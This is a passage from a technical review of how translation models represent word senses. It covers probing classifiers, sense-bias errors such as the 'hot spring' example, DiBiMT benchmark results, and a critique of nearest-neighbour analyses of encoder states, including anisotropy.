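The classifier can at best learn each noun's most common sense from the embedding. Encoder states raised accuracy by 23 to 34 points. Most of this gain came from the first layer, and each higher layer added a little more in the transformers. Tang and colleagues attribute Marvin and Koehn's different result partly to their small dataset. Marvin and Koehn also compared separate systems with different numbers of layers, rather than the layers of one system.

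The figures for the recurrent models' encoder states use only one reading direction. When Tang and colleagues joined the states from both directions, accuracy rose to 96.8% for German–English and 95.7% for German–French, close to that of the transformers. Joining the states removes most of the recurrent decoder states' apparent advantage, and for German–French the encoder states are slightly better.

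The decoder states also had an advantage unrelated to attention. Tang and colleagues forced the systems to produce the human translation, so the decoder states contained information about correct English or French words. In normal use, an earlier mistake in the translation could point to the wrong sense.

The encoder's self-attention showed the shift to context that Tang and colleagues had expected from cross-attention. In the first layer, the largest weight was on the noun itself for 87% of ambiguous nouns in German–English and 90% in German–French. This weight dropped sharply from the second layer on. In every layer, the weight on other words was also higher for ambiguous nouns than for nouns in general. These results are consistent with the encoder gathering the context needed for disambiguation, although Tang and colleagues didn't change the weights to test this.

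The accuracies may be too high because of how the data were split. About 7,400 German–English sentences supplied all 50,792 pairs, or roughly seven pairs per sentence. If the researchers chose the test pairs at random, as their description suggests, most test sentences also appeared in training with another possible translation. A classifier could then memorize the sense that goes with a particular encoder state, which the embedding baseline can't do. Keeping all of a sentence's pairs in either training or testing would rule this out.

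### The hot spring of 1988

Translation systems choose the wrong sense of some words quite predictably, which is surprising if encoder states contain the right sense in over 90% of cases. In *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020) gave Google Translate the sentence "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988". The German translation used *Quelle*, a source of water, instead of *Frühling*, the season. Without "hot", the system correctly chose the season.

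They suspected that systems rely too much on words that often occurred near one sense in the training data. To measure this, they counted how often each context word occurred with each sense, and averaged the counts over the sentence:

bias(S, sense) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ count(wᵢ, sense)

Here |S| is the number of words in the sentence. Suppose a sentence has ten words, and "hot" occurred in training 200 times with *Quelle* and 20 times with *Frühling*. If none of the other nine words occurred with either, the bias is 20 for *Quelle* and 2 for *Frühling*, and the difference of 18 favours *Quelle*.

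Emelin and colleagues tested this measure on English–German film subtitles and news with a transformer, a recurrent system and a convolutional one. They compared the bias of every mistranslated sentence with that of every correct one and found a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.73 between bias and errors. If there are no ties, a value of 0.7 means that the mistranslated sentence has the higher bias in 85% of the pairs. Sentence length had practically no correlation with errors.

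Error rates on the 3,000 sentences with the strongest bias toward a wrong sense were up to 6.1 times as high as on 3,000 random sentences. The transformer translated up to 96% of the ambiguous nouns correctly in the random sentences, but only 77% to 82% in the biased ones.

Rare senses explain part of this result, because common senses appear in more training sentences and so have higher counts. When Emelin and colleagues instead selected the 3,000 sentences with the rarest senses, 73% of the subtitle sentences and 64% of the news sentences were the same as in the earlier selection. In 2018, Tang and colleagues also found that over 80% of their systems' errors involved senses that occurred fewer than 2,000 times in the training data.

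### DiBiMT and large language models

*DiBiMT* (Campolungo, Martelli and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test of such difficult cases, and *DIBIMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2024) extended it from five language pairs to eight. It has 667 English sentences, each with an ambiguous noun or verb, and lists of good and bad translations that human annotators checked. For "He poured a shot of whiskey", for example, Italian *bicchierino* ("small glass") is good and *sparo* ("gunshot") is bad.

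Accuracy is the number of good translations divided by the number of good and bad ones. It leaves out translations that are on neither list. These are some of the 22 systems in the study, with averages over the target languages:

| System | Accuracy | Translations on neither list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.1% | 25% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 69.8% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.3% | 28% |
| DeepL | 65.7% | 15% |
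| NLLB-200, 3.3 billion parameters | 57.8% | 33% |
| Google Translate | 56.9% | 16% |
| OPUS, one model per language pair | 36.0% | 26% |
| OPUS, one multilingual model | 20.1% | 52% |

The accuracies are probably too low. Annotators reviewed some of the translations that were on neither the good nor the bad list and added them to one or the other, which raised average accuracy over all systems from 29% to 48%. Many of the remaining unlisted translations may also be correct.

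The systems were clearly biased toward common senses. When they chose a wrong sense, it was the word's most common sense in 51% of cases and more common than the correct sense in 76%. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, but its figures were similar, at 51% and 73%. For example, many systems translated "call" in "The ship will call in Honolulu tomorrow" as giving a name or getting in touch. On average, accuracy was 35 points lower for the rarest group of senses than for the most common ones.

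Martelli and colleagues tested language models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models are better at recognizing senses. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that the best ones choose the right sense of an English word in about 95% of cases. But they choose from the senses listed in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and a translation system has no such list. In its overview of earlier research, *Inspicio* (2026) says that even the strongest systems make mistakes on rare or subtle senses.

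All the models tested in the *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) mistranslated an ambiguous Yoruba phrase as a question. The benchmark collects examples that strong systems get wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they fail.

### The right sense in the state, the wrong word in the translation

One explanation for the errors is that encoder states contain less information about rare senses than the accuracies above 90% suggest. Martelli and colleagues froze the encoders of ten translation models and trained a classifier to predict WordNet senses from their states. They trained it on other English texts, so memorizing test sentences couldn't help. On a standard English test, the encoders' accuracies ranged from 68% to 81%, compared with 61% for always choosing the most common sense. On the DiBiMT sentences, they were much lower:

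| Model | Correct sense from encoder state | Correct translation |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 3.3 billion parameters | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| NLLB-200, 600 million parameters | 39.1% | 40.6% |
| M2M100, 1.2 billion parameters | 33.3% | 31.8% |
| mBART50 | 33.1% | 35.5% |
| OPUS, one model per language pair | 25.9% | 36.0% |
| OPUS, one multilingual model | 10.0% | 20.1% |

The two accuracies had a correlation of 0.95 across the ten models. Martelli and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder uses the encoder states to choose the sense. However, a larger model with more training data could be better at both tasks without one causing the other. The averages also don't show whether the classifier and the decoder fail on the same sentences.

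The OPUS models translated more words correctly than the classifier identified, possibly because their decoders make up for weak encoder states. Translation is also an easier test in one respect, since two WordNet senses can share a translation.

A translation can be wrong even when the encoder state contains the correct sense, because a classifier and a decoder use the state differently. Suppose *banque* is eight times as common as *rive* as a translation of "bank", and the information about the river in the state multiplies the odds of *rive* against *banque* by five. The odds are still 8 to 5 for *banque*, a probability of 62%. A classifier trained on equal numbers of both senses would start from even odds and give the river sense a probability of 83%.

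The decoder may also have to choose the sense before it reaches the noun. The translation of the "hot spring" sentence contains the phrase *in der heißen Quelle*. *Quelle* is feminine and *Frühling* is masculine, so the article *der* rules out *Frühling* two words before the noun. A classifier that receives the state for "spring" doesn't have this problem.

Martelli and colleagues found evidence that systems can produce the correct word but rank it too low. They ran beam search with up to 100 candidate translations. For the OPUS models with one language pair, accuracy was 35.0% with a single candidate and 35.8% for the most probable of 100. It would have been 57.3% if someone who knew the answers had picked the best of the 100. For a mid-sized NLLB-200 model, the figures were 52.4%, 54.0% and 68.2%. But a list of 100 candidates can include the right word by chance, so finding it there doesn't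 prove that the encoder state favoured the correct sense.

A direct test would apply the classifier only to the states of mistranslated words. If it still identified the correct sense, researchers could strengthen that information in the state and check whether the translation changes. Marvin and Koehn came close to the first step when they compared the clusters of correctly translated words with those of all words, but they found no clear pattern.

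Decoder-only language models need a different test, because in "the bank of the river" the model can combine "bank" with "river" only at the position of "river" or later. When the context comes first, the middle layers seem to matter. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) splits a language model's vectors into many separate features and finds that these distinguish a word's senses better from about the sixth layer onward. According to *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), earlier research with such tools had not examined whether the vectors in the last layers still separate the senses, or whether the difference appears only when the model converts those vectors into output probabilities.

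## What the nearest neighbours of encoder states show

Researchers can also study encoder states without training a classifier, by checking which other states lie closest to a given one. If the states closest to one for "signed" belong to "ratified" and "approved", the encoder has probably grouped the words by meaning. If they belong to unrelated verbs followed by the same kinds of phrases, sentence structure more likely explains the grouping. This method avoids the main objection to probing classifiers, that a classifier may learn the task by itself.

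Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, used this method to compare a recurrent encoder with a transformer encoder. They trained one system of each kind from English to German and one from German to English, then saved the top-layer encoder states for 100,000 new sentences. For words that occurred between 10 and 2,000 times, they found the ten states with the highest cosine similarity to each state:

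cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, as (1, 2) and (2, 4) do, and 0 if they are at right angles.

The same word can have different neighbours in different sentences. For example, two occurrences of "deregulation" shared none of their five nearest neighbours. Ghader notes in his thesis that one occurrence was a neighbour of the other, but not the reverse.

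### Three measures

Suppose the ten nearest states to "signed" in "signed the agreement in Paris" belong to "signed" (three times), "ratified" (twice), "approved", "initialed", "rejected", "met" and "Paris". Ghader and Monz calculate three measures from such a list:

- Embedding overlap is the share of neighbours that are also among the ten nearest neighbours of the word's embedding. If those include "ratified" and "rejected" but no other word on the list, the overlap is 3/10, or 30%.
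- WordNet coverage is the share of neighbours that WordNet relates directly to the word, as a synonym, an antonym, or a more general or more specific term. If these are "ratified", "approved" and "initialed", coverage is 4/10, or 40%. For German words, Ghader and Monz used a similar database, GermaNet.
- Tree similarity compares the smallest constituent around the word with the smallest one around each neighbour.

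For tree similarity, "signed the agreement in Paris" contains four constituents: the whole verb phrase, "the agreement", "in Paris" and "Paris". If a neighbour comes from "rejected the plan for Europe", that phrase has five, because "the plan for Europe" is itself a noun phrase. Four of the five match a constituent of the first phrase in type and position, so precision is 4/5 = 0.8. Recall is the number of matches divided by the number of constituents in the first phrase, which is 4/4 = 1.

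### The transformer leads on words, the recurrent encoder on trees

These are the results for English words in the English–German systems:

| English words | Embedding overlap, recurrent | Embedding overlap, transformer | WordNet coverage, recurrent | WordNet coverage, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 14% | 38% | 19% | 65% |
| Verbs | 29% | 39% | 49% | 77% |
| Adjectives | 19% | 32% | 15% | 66% |
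| Adverbs | 36% | 33% | 24% | 74% |
| All | 18% | 37% | 24% | 67% |

The transformer has much higher WordNet coverage than the recurrent encoder but lower tree precision (0.31 against 0.38). For German words, the transformer again has higher embedding overlap (33% against 24%) and WordNet coverage (74% against 51%), while tree precision is almost equal (0.11 against 0.12).

Ghader and Monz conclude that transformers capture word meaning better and that recurrent encoders use more of their capacity for syntax. The evidence for the claim about syntax is thin. It comes mostly from one translation direction, with one trained system of each kind, and a difference of 0.01 for German could easily disappear in a second training run. They also report no figure for randomly chosen pairs of states, which matters because short noun phrases such as "the agreement" are so common in English that many unrelated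 words would have matching trees.

### How often the neighbour is the same word

The invented list contains "signed" three times, and real lists contain such repeats too. Ghader and Monz show three neighbours of a state for "shots", and two of them also belong to "shots". They don't say how they counted these cases. In the invented example, the choice makes a large difference:

| Way of counting | Embedding overlap | WordNet coverage |
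|---|---|---|
| "Signed" counts as unrelated | 30% | 40% |
| "Signed" counts as related | 60% | 70% |
| "Signed" counts as unrelated, and each different word counts once | 29% | 43% |
| States for "signed" are left out | 43% | 57% |

The figures for adverbs suggest that a word could count as related to itself in WordNet. WordNet has no broader or narrower terms for adverbs, so an adverb's list of related words is usually short. Yet 74% of the transformer's neighbours for English adverbs were on those lists. This is hard to explain unless the lists included the adverbs themselves, which could easily happen because WordNet groups each word with its synonyms. If so, much of the transformer's lead may mean only that its nearest states more often belong to the same word.

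Other research makes this plausible. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) mixed 1,000 states of one word with 9,000 states of the ten words with the most similar embeddings, then measured the share of nearest neighbours that belonged to the original word. In a transformer trained to translate, this share declined only slightly from layer to layer, much less than in a language model that predicts the next word. The decoder has to translate each source word, so training should favour encoder states that preserve the word's identity.

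The WordNet measure also combines the related words of all of a word's senses, so neighbours related to finance count fully even when "bank" appears in a sentence about a river. High coverage therefore doesn't show that the encoder has found the right sense. The disambiguation studies tested that more directly. The lists of related words also differ in length and design. The recurrent encoder's coverage for adjectives was 15% in English but 60% in German, possibly because GermaNet arranges adjectives from general to specific and WordNet doesn't.

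Ghader argues that WordNet coverage is always higher than embedding overlap, and that encoder states therefore contain information about meaning that embeddings lack. But coverage is lower than overlap for English adjectives and adverbs in the recurrent encoder. Where it is higher, this may be because a WordNet list can contain far more than ten words, while the embedding list can't.

### Neighbours show what dominates a state

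A list of ten neighbours has room for only the strongest similarities. Suppose the first two numbers in a state identify the word and the last two identify the sentence structure. The same information can then produce opposite neighbours, depending on which part has the larger numbers:

| | Larger word part | Larger structure part |
|---|---|---|
| State | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 3, 0) |
| Same word, different structure | (3, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
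| Different word, same structure | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 3, 0) |
| Cosine with same word | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cosine with same structure | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A linear classifier could identify both the word and the structure in either case, so the transformer's states may contain as much syntax as the recurrent ones despite their lower tree precision. The lower precision may only mean that information about the word has more influence on the cosine similarity.

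One way around this problem is to compare only states of the same word. Voita and colleagues did this to study syntactic category and found, for example, that states for "is" group by category. They compared transformers trained for different tasks, but their method would also suit a comparison between transformers and recurrent encoders.

### Differences besides recurrence

Ghader and Monz's recurrent and transformer models also differ in depth, state size and translation quality. The recurrent encoder had two layers and 1,024-dimensional states, with 512 dimensions from each reading direction. The transformer encoder had six layers and 512-dimensional states. The transformer translated better on the 2017 test set, with BLEU scores of 27.4 against 25.5 into German and 31.8 against 29.6 into English.

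The transformer also has residual connections, which directly affect embedding overlap. Each layer adds its input to its output, so part of the embedding can pass straight to the top layer. Ghader and Monz left these connections out of their recurrent encoder because the connections had made translation worse in earlier experiments. They suggest that the transformer's states stay closer to the embeddings because it has no recurrence, but the residual connections could have the same effect.

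To support their conclusion about syntax, they cite *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure* (Tran, Bisazza and Monz, 2018), which tested what models predict instead of comparing their vectors. After "the keys to the cabinet", a language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Recurrent models did this slightly but consistently better than transformers, and the gap grew when more words, or more nouns like "cabinet", came between subject and verb. In a second test, the models had to identify the logical relation between two formulas. They did about equally well when trained on formulas of all lengths, but the recurrent model did better on long formulas after training only on shorter ones.

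The results were different for complete translation systems. Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Why Self-Attention?*, measured how often each system preferred a correct translation to versions with a single error. They tested agreement between German subjects and verbs more than ten words apart, and the translation of ambiguous German nouns. They later repeated the tests with recurrent systems that had the transformer's other features, such as residual feed-forward layers and several attention heads:

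| Test | Recurrent, original | Transformer, original | Recurrent, matched | Transformer, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, English–German | 95.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 96.6% |
| Senses, German–English | 84.0% | 90.3% | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Senses, German–French | 72.2% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 76.8% |

Neither design has a clear advantage in agreement. For German–English word senses, the transformer's lead shrank from 6.3 points to 1.0, so most of that lead came from features a recurrent system can also have. The large difference in WordNet coverage that Ghader and Monz found might shrink in the same way.

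Tang and colleagues also combined a transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder. Among the matched systems, it scored 87.8% on German–English senses, slightly below the fully recurrent system, and 76.5% on German–French, slightly above it. If transformer encoders captured word meaning much better than recurrent ones, replacing the recurrent encoder should have helped more.

They traced part of the conflict with Tran and colleagues to the number of attention heads, since that study had tried only two and four. With a small training set and settings copied from that study, the recurrent system got 77.7% of the agreement cases right. The transformer got 71.9% with two heads, 73.8% with four and 75.3% with eight.

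Later language models further weakened the case for recurrence, although the results conflict. *Universal Transformers* (2018) reports an average of 99.2% on the English agreement test for a modified transformer, equal to the best recurrent model at the time. According to the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), BERT was nearly perfect on this test and did better than recurrent models even on sentences that were grammatical but meaningless. But BERT's input includes the words after the verb, which the recurrent models did not have, so *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (2019) adapted the test for it.

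*Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (2019) reports that, on a broader set of sentence types, BERT and the early GPT model did no better than recurrent models in seven of ten conditions, despite being trained on far more data. In *Does BERT really agree?* (2022), Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau found that BERT handled simple nonsense sentences well but failed when even one misleading noun was present. None of these models was a translation encoder, so these results don't show which kind of encoder represents the source sentence better.

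### Reading direction and position

Ghader and Monz's analysis of the two reading directions avoids some of these problems, because the forward and backward halves of the recurrent encoder have the same size and training:

| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding overlap | 12% | 24% |
| WordNet coverage | 18% | 29% |
| Tree precision | 0.39 | 0.30 |

In Ghader's interpretation, the backward half captures word meaning and the forward half captures syntax. English word order could also explain the forward half's advantage on syntax trees. In "a new trade agreement", the forward half has processed the whole noun phrase by the time it reaches "agreement", while the backward half has processed only what follows. The forward half might lose its advantage in a language that puts adjectives after nouns.

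In the combined recurrent states, embedding overlap and WordNet coverage rose until about the fifth word of a sentence and then fell, which did not happen in the transformer. Ghader and Monz suggest that information about the context gradually displaces information about the word. The forward half fits this explanation, since its overlap declined towards the end of the sentence. The backward half starts at the end, so its overlap should have declined towards the beginning, but it was almost constant except at the very beginning.

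States near the beginning or end of a sentence also had closer neighbours in the recurrent encoder. Ghader and Monz describe this as a lower variance, but their formula is

v = (1/n) Σₖ (1 − xₖ)²

where xₖ is the cosine similarity of the k-th neighbour. This is the average squared distance. If all ten neighbours have a similarity of 0.5, their distances don't vary at all, yet the formula gives 0.25. The result therefore means that the neighbours were closer, not that they were all about equally close.

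Similar positions in a sentence may themselves bring encoder states closer together. Ghader divided sentences into ten equal parts and found that neighbours of words near the beginning or end often came from the same part of their own sentences. Some had nothing else in common with the word, in meaning or syntax. This bias came almost entirely from the backward half of the encoder states. Recurrence can't be the only cause of such effects, because Voita and colleagues could still see a word's position in the top layer of their transformer translation encoder.

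### Closeness and what the decoder uses

In many language models, almost all vectors point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found it in BERT, GPT-2 and the recurrent model ELMo. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine similarity between random words was close to 1. This isn't necessarily a problem for a neighbour analysis, which needs only the ranking of similarities. But a few large numbers in a vector can determine its neighbours even if the model hardly uses those numbers, and the ranking is then misleading.

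Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that in four transformer language models, a few of the numbers in a word's vector can dominate its similarity to other vectors. They call these numbers "rogue dimensions". In the last layer of one of the models, XLNet, one of the 768 numbers averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0. In BERT's eleventh layer, removing a single number changed the similarities so much that the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. A word's nearest neighbours could therefore change completely.

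Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual numbers in the vectors to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the numbers that dominated the cosine had very little effect. Those numbers mainly responded to full stops and to the first position in the text, which resembles the positional bias that Ghader found. Bau and colleagues had identified neurons in recurrent translation encoders that mostly track position. Such neurons might explain some of the unrelated neighbours in Ghader's results, although nobody seems to have tested this on his encoders.

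Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing the vectors before comparing them:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Standardizing replaces each number x in the vector with (x − μ)/σ, where μ is its average over many words and σ is its standard deviation. A number that varies by hundreds then has no more influence than one that varies by tenths. In all but BERT's early layers, standardizing brought cosine similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity. The last layers, which had seemed poor at representing meaning, then did about as well as the middle ones.

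*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that syntax may itself lead models to concentrate their vectors in a few directions, so a correction that reduces the influence of those directions could also hide some syntactic information. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examined layers where 21 language models seemed to represent all languages alike, and found that a linear classifier could still identify the language from directions that the usual analysis discards. Anisotropy isn't limited to transformers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.9999 between raw states of Mamba, a language model without attention.

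Even a well-corrected cosine similarity wouldn't show what the decoder uses. Each attention head's key and value matrices can shrink some directions in the encoder states and enlarge others, so two close neighbours may contribute quite different vectors to the translation. Finding neighbours among the value vectors would come closer to comparing what the decoder receives. Replacing a state with its neighbour and translating the sentence again would show whether the two are interchangeable.

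Nearest neighbours have recently also been used to describe the vectors that language models compute from images. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared these vectors with vectors for words in context, taken from nearly three million image captions. Across 15 models, GPT-5 judged that 68% of the image vectors had at least one word among their five nearest neighbours that fitted the image. When the comparison used the model's word embeddings instead, the figure was 32%. Word vectors that include context were therefore much better labels for image vectors than embeddings were.
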